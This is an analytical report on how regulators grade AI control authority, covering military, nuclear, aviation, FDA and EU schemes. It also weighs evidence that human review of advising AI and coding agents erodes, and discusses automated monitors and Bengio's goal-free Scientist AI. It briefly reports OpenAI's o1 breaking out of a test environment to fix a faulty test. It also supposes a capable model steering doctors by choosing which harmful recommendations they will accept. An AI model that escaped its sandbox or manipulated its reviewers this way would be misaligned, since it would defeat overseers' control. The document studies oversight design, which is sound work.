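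Average accuracy also doesn't show how serious the errors are. A score of 92% could reflect many small errors or a few disastrous ones. Doctors who review a model's output might lower its average score by rejecting good advice and still prevent a fatal tenfold overdose. In a trial that reported only average scores, their review would look like a failure.

A hospital with a simulated ward could run the missing experiment. It would randomly assign doctors and nurses to four groups. In one the model would run the pump while a nurse watched, in another it would recommend doses, and in a third it would check doctors' orders. The fourth group would work without the model. All four would treat the same simulated patients, and the researchers would record how many wrong doses reached a patient, how large each error was, and how long it lasted.

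The experiment would have to be fairly large. Suppose 2% of doses are wrong when the model runs the pump and 1% are wrong when a doctor reviews its recommendations. An 80% chance of detecting that difference would require about 2,300 doses in each group, and more in practice because one doctor's decisions tend to be similar. The experiment would also have to run long enough for staff to get used to the model, since staff who had just started using it would still be checking its work.

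## How standards and regulators grade control authority

Regulators have to decide how much testing a system needs without waiting for an experiment like that. Most of them start from control authority, which is how much a system can do before a person or device can stop it. Control authority depends on the equipment and procedures around the model as well as on the model itself. The same insulin model has more of it on a pump with no maximum rate than on one with a limit, and more on a ward where nurses test blood every four hours than on one where they test every hour.

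Official schemes for weapons, nuclear plants, aircraft and medical software all use some version of this idea, as does the EU's general law on AI. They differ in whether they also consider the severity of a failure, the time available to respond, and independent checks on the output.

### The US military standard

*MIL-STD-882E* (2012) is the US Department of Defense's standard for system safety. The current version is the Air Force's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023). For hardware, engineers grade a risk by the severity of the possible accident and its probability, which they can often estimate from the record of similar parts. New software has no such record, so the standard replaces probability with how much control the software has over the hardware.

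Engineers start with a hazard and assign the software to one of five control categories, according to *MIL-STD-882E*, a briefing on the standard (Smith, 2012). They combine the category with the severity of the accident to get an index from 1 to 5, which determines how thoroughly they must examine the software.

| Control category | What the software does | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
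|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hardware, with no planned way to detect a fault safely and step in before an accident | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls hardware, but independent safety mechanisms have time to step in; or displays information on which an operator must act immediately | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that a person or another controller must complete, or generates safety-critical information for critical decisions; in both cases redundant, independent safeguards cover each hazardous condition | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
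| 4. Influential | Generates safety-related information for an operator's decisions, but the operator does not have to act to avoid an accident | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | Neither controls safety-significant hardware nor provides safety-significant information | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

An accident is catastrophic if it could cause a death, a permanent total disability or a loss of at least $10 million. Index 1 requires engineers to analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and to run in-depth safety tests. Index 2 omits the code analysis, and index 3 also omits the design analysis. Index 4 requires only safety tests, and index 5 requires no further safety work. If a team skips the work for index 1, it must record the software's contribution to risk as high. The programme manager must then fund the work or ask for formal acceptance of the risk.

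An insulin overdose can kill, so the first severity column applies to the insulin model. On the pump, the model gets index 1, whether or not a nurse has time to intervene. On the doctor's screen, it could fall into category 3 and get index 2, which would let the engineers skip only the code analysis. Category 3 requires redundant, independent safeguards, so a doctor who has only the model's number would not be enough. Category 4 isn't available, because the standard uses "safety-related" only for marginal or negligible harm.

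The second half of category 2 groups some displays with software that controls equipment. Suppose a nurse relies on a screen to know when a patient's glucose is falling dangerously and the pump must be stopped at once. If the screen freezes, the nurse doesn't know to stop the pump, and the patient is harmed just as if a controller had failed. TCAS, the collision-avoidance system at Überlingen, also fits this description.

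A note in the standard makes this part of category 2 harder to apply. It describes the time available as not exceeding the time the operator needs, which would leave no time to spare. The drafters may have meant that the time needed does not exceed the time available.

*Assessing the Software Control Autonomy of System Functions in Safety-Critical Systems* (Tran, Tran and Tran, 2022) found almost no published advice on how to choose a category. It proposes starting every function in category 1 and lowering it only if its design matches the description of a lower category. It counts redundant controllers as independent only if they are developed separately, use data from different sources, and decide, act and fail separately. A doctor who reads the same chart as the model would not meet this test. However, the paper's reading of category 3 leaves out information used for critical decisions,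 so an analyst who followed it would have trouble categorizing a system that advises.

In *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions*, a paper for the US Navy, Nagy and Sivapragasam (2021) argue that engineers probably can't do the code analysis that index 1 requires when the software is a machine learning model. They recommend reducing the software's autonomy to category 3. This removes the requirement to analyse the code, but index 2 still requires an analysis of the design. They also ask what that analysis would mean for a neural network that even its developer barely understands.

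### Four regions for nuclear plants

The nuclear regulators of Canada, the UK and the US, CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC, sort AI systems by how much autonomy they have and how much a failure would matter:

| | AI assists a person's decision | AI decides, with human supervision or little human involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Failure has minimal or no effect on safety or security | Region one | Region two |
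| Failure could significantly affect safety or security | Region three | Region four |

Developers may have more flexibility in region one. Region three includes AI that helps to design or maintain safety systems. An undetected error there could be serious, but people can check the output before using it, and the regulators expect those checks to be robust. Region four includes AI that optimises a reactor's control and protection. This AI must either work properly or be backed by more robust equipment that can limit the harm if it fails.

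People might also be able to check the output in region four, but not "within a reasonable time limit". On a ward, this limit would depend on workload. Suppose the insulin model proposes a new rate every five minutes for each of 12 patients, and a nurse needs three minutes to check each one. Checking the 144 rates produced each hour would take 432 minutes, so the ward would need more than seven nurses checking rates full-time. If the model proposed one rate per patient every four hours, checking them all would take 36 minutes in each four-hour period.

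A system that seems to belong in the low-significance regions can still affect safety indirectly. In the regulators' example, an AI analyses maintenance data for the turbine that drives a plant's generator and looks for work the operator can cut. With less maintenance, the turbine is more likely to shut down needlessly, which can trigger a reactor shutdown that relies on the reactor's safety systems. If such shutdowns rise from one a year to five, and the safety systems are equally reliable each time, those systems will fail five times as often. The AI does not act on the reactor, and each cut it proposes could look harmless on its own.

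The regulators describe the regions as one way to think about risk and do not attach numbers to them. The document is neither a requirement nor formal guidance, so an operator can't rely on a system's region to get it approved.

### Levels of AI in aviation

In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, lists four levels of AI:

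| Level | Relationship between the AI and its user |
|---|---|
| 0. Non-decisional information automation | The AI gathers and analyses information without direct interaction with the user or any link to decision-making |
| 1. Augmentation and assistance | The AI helps a person gather information, analyse it or decide |
| 2. Cooperation or collaboration | The AI makes decisions or takes actions automatically under human oversight |
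| 3. Advanced automation | The AI operates with little or no human intervention in real time |

The level does not depend on how severe an error would be or how much time a person has to catch it. An AI that suggests a route to save fuel and one that tells a pilot to climb to avoid a collision would both be at level 1, although a pilot has much less time to question the second.

EASA accounts for severity separately, by asking for more evidence when the safety risk is greater and when people rely more on the AI. A tool used by an approved aviation organisation may not need qualification, which is a formal demonstration that it is fit for its purpose, if people fully and independently verify its output. If they rely on the output without such a check, the tool needs qualification that matches the risk.

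Suppose an airline uses AI to set how often mechanics inspect a part for cracks. If engineers recalculate every interval by another method, they should catch an AI error before it affects the aircraft. Verification would not be full if they checked only one interval in ten, or independent if they used a second copy of the same model. Confirming that mechanics follow the schedule would not reveal a wrong interval, just as inspecting Sleipner's walls did not reveal the design error. Full verification may take so much work that the tool saves little time.

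Most of the new framework was still a proposal in 2026. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in response to the EU AI Act. In June, EASA (2026) opened a draft of its third concept paper for comment until 12 August. The draft extends the agency's technical guidance to level 3, where the human user may be remote or absent. For levels that keep a person involved, the September paper warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests that authorities ask whether the person's expected role is realistic in abnormal conditions.

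### Clinical advice in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration regulates medical devices, including some software. A 2016 law excludes certain software that supports clinical decisions, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), final guidance from January 2026, explains how the agency interprets the exclusion. Software must meet all four criteria to qualify:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals or patterns.
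2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a test result or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's judgement and does not replace or direct it.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

FDA recommends that makers meet the fourth criterion by identifying the software's inputs and describing in plain language how they developed and tested it. The output should also identify missing or unexpected patient data. In one of the agency's examples, software suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, and the doctor has plenty of time to consider them. The software is still a device because its maker does not adequately disclose which information it uses, how it was tested on different groups of patients, or what led to a particular recommendation.

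Time-critical software automatically fails the fourth criterion because a professional probably has no time to review the basis of its advice. Software that predicts a patient's risk of a heart attack or stroke can be exempt from device regulation if it estimates long-term risk, but not if it predicts the risk for the next 24 hours. The same reasoning applies to an advisory system that a doctor must consult in an emergency, even though the doctor formally makes the decision.

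FDA also considers automation bias, including errors of commission and omission. It says the bias increases in urgent situations, citing a 2004 conference paper. Later evidence is less clear, since the countdown in the pathology experiment had mixed effects. But the rule makes sense even if urgency doesn't affect bias, because even a sceptical doctor can't look up the studies behind a recommendation in 30 seconds.

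The 2026 changes partly reassigned these concerns to different criteria. The law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that the agency moved automation bias to the fourth criterion and split its analysis of time-critical advice between the third and fourth. Under the earlier version, such advice automatically failed the third. National Law Review reported that some of the old wording remained, possibly by mistake. The agency deleted more of it in a correction later in January, but many of its examples still cite both criteria.

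FDA is also more lenient in the new guidance towards software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list. It does not intend to enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. As National Law Review points out, FDA does not explain how it will decide that only one option is appropriate.

An insulin adviser would probably still be a device. The FDA treats a single laboratory glucose result as medical information but continuous sensor readings as a pattern, so a model that analysed those readings would fail the first criterion. It also lists software that calculates a mealtime insulin dose for a patient as a device, partly because the decision is time-critical and partly because the user is not a health professional.

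The severity of possible harm has little influence on whether software is regulated as a device. Software that ranks chemotherapy drugs for a doctor can fall outside device regulation, while software that diagnoses bronchitis from the sound of a cough is a device. The wrong cancer drug could do much more harm, but the doctor can read the studies behind the ranking and has time to do so. The guidance does not generally require evidence that doctors read these studies, although it suggests some developers may need to test usability.

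### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act imposes its main safety requirements on "high-risk" systems. Some are safety components of regulated products, and others have a use listed in an annex to the Act, such as assessing creditworthiness or marking exams. The law firm Mishcon de Reya quotes an exemption for listed systems that pose no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The Act's *Article 6 classification rules for high risk AI systems* set four conditions, any one of which can qualify a system:

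- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of something a person has already completed.
- It detects decision patterns, or deviations from them, and is not meant to replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review.
- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment that the annex covers.

Sorting loan applications by document type would be a preparatory or procedural task, but scoring the applicants would not be exempt, because a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. The EU's Court of Justice closed a similar gap in data protection law when it ruled on SCHUFA's credit scores.

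Providers decide for themselves whether the exemption applies. They must document their reasoning, register the system in an EU database, and show the assessment to authorities on request. According to the law firm Freshfields, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) lets a component of a larger system stay outside the high-risk category only if it is genuinely separable and does not contribute to the high-risk purpose. A company therefore couldn't exempt an AI agent by describing each of its steps as preparation for the next.

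For safety components in products, the consequences of failure can override an AI system's stated role. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* excluded AI used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, convenience or automation. But the exclusion does not apply if a malfunction would endanger health or safety, so a manufacturer can't avoid the rules by calling a dangerous function "assistance".

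Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of automation bias, reject or override an output, and stop the system. The oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. If a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other physical traits, at least two people must generally verify the match before anyone acts on it.

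The high-risk rules, including Articles 6 and 14, do not apply yet. The July regulation postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the annex and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Systems on the market by the relevant date will generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

### What each scheme counts

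Of these schemes, only EASA's levels grade by role alone, and EASA adds its principle of proportionate evidence when deciding what to require.

| Scheme | Role or autonomy | Severity | Time to respond | Independent verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US military standard | Five control categories | Combined with the category | Helps separate the categories | Independent safeguards can lower the category |
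| Nuclear regions | AI assists or AI decides | Minimal or significant | Separates regions three and four | Must be possible in region three |
| European aviation levels | Levels 0 to 3 | Not counted | Not counted | Not counted |
| European aviation tools | Degree of reliance | Evidence must match the risk | Not counted | Can remove the need for qualification |
| US clinical guidance | Supports judgement or directs it | Not a separate criterion | Time-critical advice fails | The professional must be able to review the basis |
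| EU exemption for listed uses | Preparatory and other minor tasks | No significant risk of harm | Not counted | Proper human review, in one condition |

"Independent" also means different things in aviation and medicine. For aviation tools, somebody has to verify the output itself. Under the US clinical guidance, a doctor has to be able to judge the basis for a recommendation, but the software's maker can supply much of the information. A doctor could review an insulin model's method, agree with it, and still approve a dose based on a misread weight. Recalculating the dose from a fresh measurement would catch that error.

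### Where monitors fit badly

Most of these schemes focus on wrong outputs, but a monitor that misses a problem may produce no output. Nobody can verify an alarm that didn't sound, so the nuclear regulators' distinction between regions three and four is hard to apply. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC come closer to addressing missed problems when they ask whether a tool can miss an existing fault, and they expect the answer to influence the tool's safety classification.

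The FDA treats monitoring software differently depending on what it detects. Alerts about dangerous drug combinations can fall outside device regulation, while alarms for sepsis or stroke are devices because they give a specific diagnosis and require a fast response. This distinction makes sense when an alert appears, but if the software misses a dangerous combination of two new drugs, the doctor has no recommendation to review, and a clear explanation of how the software works may not reveal the danger.

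Two of the EU's exemption conditions seem to describe monitors. One covers systems that improve work a person has completed, and the other covers systems that detect deviations from earlier decisions. The Act's preamble gives the example of software that checks whether a teacher has departed from their usual grading pattern. If the software misses a deviation, the pupil is no worse off than without it, as long as teachers mark just as carefully when they know it is there. The experiments on reliance give some reason to doubt that they would.

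In aviation, a monitor that only warns a person would be at level 1, and one that blocks a command under human oversight would be at level 2. A filter that determines which maintenance reports an engineer reads is harder to place. It affects decisions about the reports it leaves out, even though it can work in the background without interacting with anyone, which would suggest level 0.

The military standard deals best with urgent alarms. If the insulin model checks doctors' orders and a doctor must respond immediately to stop an overdose, it belongs in category 2 and gets index 1. The same model could get index 2 as an adviser with enough independent safeguards. Index 1 requires more work, which is reasonable for the alarm if staff stop checking orders when it is silent. A filter that sends suspicious orders to a pharmacist has no obvious category, since it neither commands the pump nor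 requires immediate action. Under Tran and colleagues' method, the filter would start in category 1 and stay there unless engineers could show that something else would catch the wrong orders it let through.

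## Testing the argument that distance from action makes AI safer

Most official schemes ask for less evidence about an AI system when a person or device stands between it and the outcome. They rely on an argument that can seem too obvious to test. Its most defensible version has four premises:

1. Harm needs a change in the world.
2. Only an acting AI makes that change itself.
3. In the other roles, a person or device stands between the AI's error and the harm, and stops some of the errors.
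4. The role that an organisation assigns to an AI is the role it has in use.

If all four are true, an AI should contribute less to hazard when it advises or monitors than when it acts. The argument is about the same model in different roles on the same task. It is consistent with advisers sometimes contributing to disasters, so a case like the Sleipner platform doesn't refute it.

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made an early version of the argument in 2011. He distinguished a "tool", which works out the best action and displays it, from an "agent", which works out the best action and carries it out. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which suggests a route and leaves the driving to the user. The essayist Gwern Branwen quotes him at length and disagrees with him in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*.

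### Harm and change

Harm does seem to require a change in the world, but this claim is of limited use because the change can happen without anyone acting. If a patient with type 1 diabetes gets no insulin, their blood glucose rises and they become dangerously ill. An AI can therefore contribute to harm by leaving a process alone, as a monitor does when it misses a wrong order.

Text can also harm the person who reads it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of chatbots that tell users what they want to hear, which can hurt psychologically vulnerable people by confirming dangerous beliefs. Nobody else reviews the answer before the user reads it, so if a change in someone's beliefs counts as a change in the world, a chatbot that only produces text can cause one directly.

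### Changes that pass through people

Such chatbots are a problem for the claim that only an acting AI changes the world directly. So are filters and interlocks, which take effect without anyone's approval. A defender of the claim can classify all of these as acting, whatever their makers call them. The claim then stays true, but the argument no longer gives a reason to think that many products sold as monitors or assistants are safer.

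Advice to many people at once is harder to reclassify. Gwern points out that Google Maps changes traffic because many drivers follow its suggested routes. If the app sends 500 drivers down the same side street, the street jams. Each driver could refuse the route, but none can see that the other 499 have the same advice, so leaving the decision to each driver doesn't prevent the jam. Similarly, if a model recommended the same antibiotic for most chest infections in a region, each prescription might be reasonable for the patient while resistant bacteria spread.

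When an AI only advises, people can stop errors that are visible in a single recommendation. Most drivers won't follow a route into a river, and a doctor may notice a dose ten times too high. The argument is therefore stronger for a wrong dose than for harm that builds up across thousands of recommendations that each look reasonable.

### How many errors get through

The claim that a person or device stops some errors is quantitative, and it leaves out the errors that people add. Invented numbers can illustrate how much that omission matters.

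Take 10,000 drug orders. A prescriber working alone gets 4% wrong, or 400, and the model gets 1% wrong. The number of wrong orders that get through is:

acting = N × e

advising = N × [e × a + (1 − e) × r × h]

monitoring = N × h × (1 − d × c)

As before, e is the model's error rate and h is the prescriber's. The prescriber accepts a share a of wrong recommendations and rejects a share r of correct ones, and a monitor flags a share d of wrong orders. N is the number of orders, and c is the share of those flags that prescribers heed.

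When the model acts, 100 wrong orders get through. Suppose that when it advises, prescribers accept 60% of its 100 wrong recommendations, so 60 wrong orders get through. They also reject 5% of its 9,900 correct recommendations and get their usual 4% of those orders wrong. That adds about 20 wrong orders, for a total of about 80. Suppose that when the model monitors, it flags 90% of the prescribers' 400 errors, and they correct 80% of the flagged errors. That fixes 288 errors, and 112 get through.

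The table also covers a worse model, which is wrong in 10% of orders, and adds an independent dose limit that stops 80% of errors in every role:

| | Model wrong in 1% | Model wrong in 10% | 1%, with dose limit | 10%, with dose limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriber alone | 400 | 400 | 80 | 80 |
| Acting | 100 | 1,000 | 20 | 200 |
| Advising | 80 | 618 | 16 | 124 |
| Monitoring | 112 | 112 | 22 | 22 |

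With the better model, patients get slightly more wrong orders when it monitors (112) than when it acts (100). A defender could object that the prescribers made all 112 of the errors under monitoring, which matters for deciding who is to blame. But if an AI contributes to hazard only by making wrong orders more likely than they would be without it, the model's contribution is negative in both roles. When it acts, it replaces 400 wrong orders with 100.

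With the worse model, distance from action helps a great deal. Errors fall from 1,000 when it acts to 618 when it advises, although patients would still be better off with no adviser, because the hospital would then have only 400. Monitoring stays at 112 errors only if the worse model is as good as the better one at spotting other people's errors, which is unlikely. If it flagged 60% of them instead of 90%, 208 errors would get through.

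Human review can also add more errors than it removes. With these acceptance and rejection rates, advising leads to fewer errors than acting only if the model's error rate is above about 0.5%. A model that was wrong in 0.1% of orders would lead to 10 errors if it acted and about 26 if it advised, because prescribers would introduce 20. With the 1% model, review stops helping once prescribers accept more than about 80% of wrong recommendations, which is around the top of the range that experiments have found.

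The advising formula slightly undercounts errors because it assumes that prescribers who reject a wrong recommendation always order correctly. If they made errors at their usual rate in those cases, the totals would be 81 and 634. But counting errors also undervalues review, because prescribers probably catch more of the tenfold errors than the small ones. The 80 errors that remain may therefore be milder on average than the original 100.

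### Dose limits and careless prescribers

For the better model, adding the dose limit matters much more than changing the role. An acting model with a limit lets through 20 wrong orders, compared with 80 for an adviser without one.

The limit and the reviewer may also catch the same errors. Suppose that all 40 wrong recommendations that prescribers reject are for large doses that the limit would have stopped anyway. The limit then lets through 20 of the model's errors whether the model acts or advises. When the model advises, 4 of the prescribers' own 20 errors also get through, for a total of 24 errors compared with 20 when it acts. A hospital with a good dose limit should therefore want its reviewers to look for errors that the limit can't catch, such as a normal dose of the wrong drug.

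A monitor can also make prescribers less careful. With these numbers, it does net harm when their error rate rises above:

h / (1 − d × c) = 0.04 / 0.28 ≈ 14%

For the monitor to do net harm, prescribers would have to make more than three and a half times as many errors as before, which seems unlikely for people who know that a mistake can kill. With a weaker monitor, a much smaller increase would be enough. If it flagged only a third of errors, it would do net harm once the prescribers' error rate passed about 5.5%.

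### Whether the assigned role lasts

All these figures assume that prescribers keep checking. The most detailed evidence on whether people keep checking comes from software development. A coding agent is an AI that writes code and runs commands on a developer's computer. It is an adviser when it has to ask permission before each command, but it acts once the developer turns those requests off.

In some products, the AI's role is a setting. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes scientific computing software with three modes. In "assist" mode, the agent proposes changes and the user makes them. In "approve" mode, the default, the agent makes many changes itself but requests approval before making the riskier ones. In "autopilot" mode, it never requests approval. The default mode requires approval for any edit outside the user's project folders, because the agent might otherwise change the file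 that determines which actions it can take without approval.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask for approval by default. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of its requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests switched off. About 62% of users had at some point switched them off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

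If 97% of commands are harmless, a careful developer would approve 97% of them, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped checking. To test whether people check, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. If prescribers accepted wrong recommendations as often as these testers accepted the dangerous command, about 106 wrong orders would get through in the drug calculation when the AI advises, more than when it acts.

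The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than most developers. On the other hand, they knew someone was evaluating them, and the commands were obviously dangerous. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in agents that can work without interruption. Still, even tripling the 13.6% catch rate would leave most of the dangerous commands approved.

Developers in other studies describe similar habits. One of those interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) clicked through repeated requests without looking closely, and another sometimes went straight to bypassing them. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The rate was only slightly lower among those who carefully reviewed the agent's code (61%) than among those who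 didn't (67%). Code review can't replace reviewing the actions themselves, since the finished code may contain no trace of a password the agent read or a file it deleted.

Coding mistakes are often easy to undo, so a developer who skips checks may be acting reasonably. But in the survey by Wu and colleagues, the 65 developers whose systems could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported more unreviewed approvals than the others for six of the seven types of action. The survey relied on volunteers' reports of their own behaviour, and these developers may simply have used agents more or been more candid. Even so, the result does not support the idea that high stakes are enough to keep people checking.

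*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents harming users' files. Poor review by the user contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the agent's actions were approved automatically, and in 31, the approval request didn't make clear what the command would do. For example, a request to run a file called "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains. The study covers only cases that went wrong, so it can't show how often automatic approval causes harm.

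Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) interprets the drift more favourably. New users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users who had run 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that they had moved from approving each step to stepping in when something went wrong.

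This is plausible, but people step in when an AI is acting, so the role has still changed. Stepping in also works only when the person notices the problem in time. Many interruptions had little to do with safety. Across all users, 32% of interruptions were to supply missing context or corrections, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

In August 2026 Anthropic changed Claude Code's default for most individual and team subscribers to an automated check, which blocks commands it classifies as dangerous and lets the rest run. For these users, Claude Code is now by default an acting AI with a monitoring AI in place of the person. In the experiment, the automated check stopped 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. Testers refused only 6 of the 116 it missed, so adding their review would have raised the total to 943.

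The comparison is with typical reviewers, not careful ones. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of the check missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions, usually because it detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. Anthropic warned that the check does not replace careful human review of high-stakes systems.

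Formal rules may also make it easier to grant authority than to take it back. Carlucci and colleagues pieced together how AI companies govern their own use of coding agents from published safety frameworks and laws. They identified someone with the authority to expand that use but nobody with matching authority to reduce it. The companies may have such a person without mentioning it publicly.

### The pressure to remove the person

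Gwern expects the same drift wherever AI gives advice, and his first reason is economic. As the model gets faster, the reviewer takes up a larger share of the total time. If review takes half the time of each decision, even an infinitely fast model can only double the speed of the whole process. A competitor can avoid that limit by removing the reviewer.

Gwern's best example is "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of a computer. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. Later, players mostly chose among moves the program suggested. Gwern says that by about 2007, teams increasingly lost because the human made a mistake, sometimes by clicking on the wrong square. In about a decade, the program had gone from monitoring to advising to playing most of the game itself.

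Gwern's other reason is that acting makes a system more capable. An agent can choose which data to examine, run an experiment, or spend longer on a hard question. It can also choose to only give advice, so in principle it should do at least as well as a tool. One reply is that a model can learn a great deal by predicting fixed data, so tools and agents will specialise. But the market seems to be moving toward agents, at least in software. Wu and colleagues cite a Stack Overflow survey in which 31% of developers used agents in 2025, and a smaller follow-up in April 2026 that put the figure at 59%.

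Two related arguments concern the AI itself more than its buyers. *Tools want to become agents* argues that if someone asks a tool for the best plan to reach a goal, that plan could be to let the tool act, since it may be the most capable resource its owner has. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that training a model to solve harder problems tends to make it behave more like an agent, whatever its developers intend. It cites OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of a test environment to fix a faulty test.

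Regulation or fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the drift, as Gwern accepts. The pressure also depends on the task. If a patient needs a new insulin rate every four hours and a doctor needs a minute to check it, removing the doctor barely speeds up treatment. But the hospital would save on staff time, which may be enough reason to remove the doctor anyway.

### AI designed to have no goals

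Yoshua Bengio wants to build AI that is safer because it isn't an agent. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, goals and ways to affect the world, and that removing any one of these would prevent most ways of losing control of it. Their proposed "Scientist AI" would explain observations and estimate probabilities. It would have no goals, and its only output would be answers to questions.

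Having a model advise the doctor instead of controlling the pump limits how it can affect the world, but doesn't change its goals. That limit may be enough when the danger is a misplaced decimal point. But a very capable model with goals of its own could pursue them through the doctor, by choosing what to recommend and how to explain it. The drug calculation would overestimate the protection from human review in that case, because the model could select the harmful recommendations that a doctor was most likely to accept.

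The 2026 paper sets out how training might avoid this. Developers would never reward the system for what happens after people use its predictions, so training would give it no reason to steer events. They would also label most of its training text as claims that people made. The system would then learn to explain why people write what they do, rather than to imitate them as an ordinary language model does.

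Bengio and colleagues prove an upper limit on the chance that training still produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group when possible predictors are grouped by their training scores. C is the most that training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. The proof assumes that dangerous predictors are rare and that training doesn't happen to favour them. The paper gives reasons to expect both, but it specifies what some parts of the system must do without providing a finished method for building them.

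The guarantee covers harms that require many coordinated wrong predictions, the kind a deceptive AI would have to make. It does not cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse. For example, it would not cover an overdose caused by misreading a patient's weight, so a hospital using Scientist AI would still need to know its error rate and what would catch the errors.

People could also turn a system without goals into part of an agent. The 2025 paper describes a user who repeatedly asks Scientist AI what an agent would do to achieve some goal and has other software carry out the answers. Scientist AI would only answer questions, but it and the software together would act as an agent. To prevent this, Bengio and colleagues would use another copy of Scientist AI as a monitor that withholds an answer if the estimated probability of harm is too high.

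They want that monitor to be at least as capable as the AI it checks, so it can't be a simple checker like one that could limit an insulin pump. They may have no alternative, because a few fixed rules can't tell whether an answer about chemistry would help someone build a weapon, but their monitor will be much harder to test than a simple checker.

### Hazard as a property of the whole system

A more general objection to the argument comes from system safety, the field that Nancy Leveson helped to found. Researchers in this field treat safety as an emergent property, meaning that it depends on how the parts of a system interact, and no part has a level of hazard of its own. Dobbe (2025) argues in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* that designers can build safety into a whole system but not into an AI model alone. Dobbe had earlier applied Leveson's work to AI in *System Safety and Artificial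 Intelligence* (2022).

The first flight of the European Ariane 5 rocket, in 1996, illustrates the point. Engineers had reused the position-tracking software from Ariane 4, where it had worked safely for years. Ariane 5 picked up sideways speed faster, and a number became too large for the space the software had reserved for it. The rocket veered off course and broke up within a minute of launch.

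The drug calculation also supports this view. The model that is wrong in 1% of orders lets through from 16 to 112 wrong orders, depending on its role and whether there is a dose limit, so no single figure can describe its hazard.

An AI system's role still matters. If a hospital knows only that a model acts, it can infer that nobody approves the output and that a limit or a delay will have to stop any errors. If the model advises, a reviewer is at least supposed to check the output. Role therefore predicts which barriers exist, and a regulator who has to sort hundreds of products before visiting any wards needs some such predictor. The quality of the model matters too. Raising its error rate from 1% to 10% multiplied the number of wrong orders by ten when it acted and by nearly eight when it advised. On the system-safety view, neither the model nor its role is enough on its own to establish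 the hazard level, but both can be evidence about the system.

The two approaches can also support each other. *AI Safety* (2026) presents Scientist AI as one component of a wider system that also needs independent verification and operational controls. Dobbe's objection applies to anyone who treats Scientist AI as sufficient on its own.

A prediction of hazard based on a system's role can still be wrong for a particular hospital. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) warns that many approaches to AI safety push responsibility onto front-line developers and the people who use the tools. Calling a system "advisory" can do this if the person expected to review its advice has not been given the time or information to do so. Carlucci and colleagues list as a hazard a state in which safeguards no longer match a model's autonomy in practice. A hospital would be in that state if it had assessed its insulin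 model as an adviser and later let the pump accept recommendations automatically at night, when fewer doctors are available.

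## The oversight each role needs

The insulin model's role determines where its errors are most likely to go uncaught, so a hospital should choose safeguards that suit the role. Training doctors about automation bias doesn't help if the model sets the dose without their seeing it. If the model is only a monitor, a maximum rate on the pump won't reveal that the model has stopped working.

### Limits and fallbacks for acting AI

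An AI that acts needs a defined operating range, the set of conditions its developers have tested it in. For the insulin model, this might be adults on a general ward whose glucose sensor has sent a reading in the last ten minutes. Separate software should check those conditions, since a model that makes an error about a patient may not detect it. EASA suggests that aviation authorities also ask what a system should not be used for. Waymo's crash record is good evidence for this approach, but only on the kinds of roads where its cars drove. But doctors still have to treat everyone outside the range, and those patients may take up most of their time.

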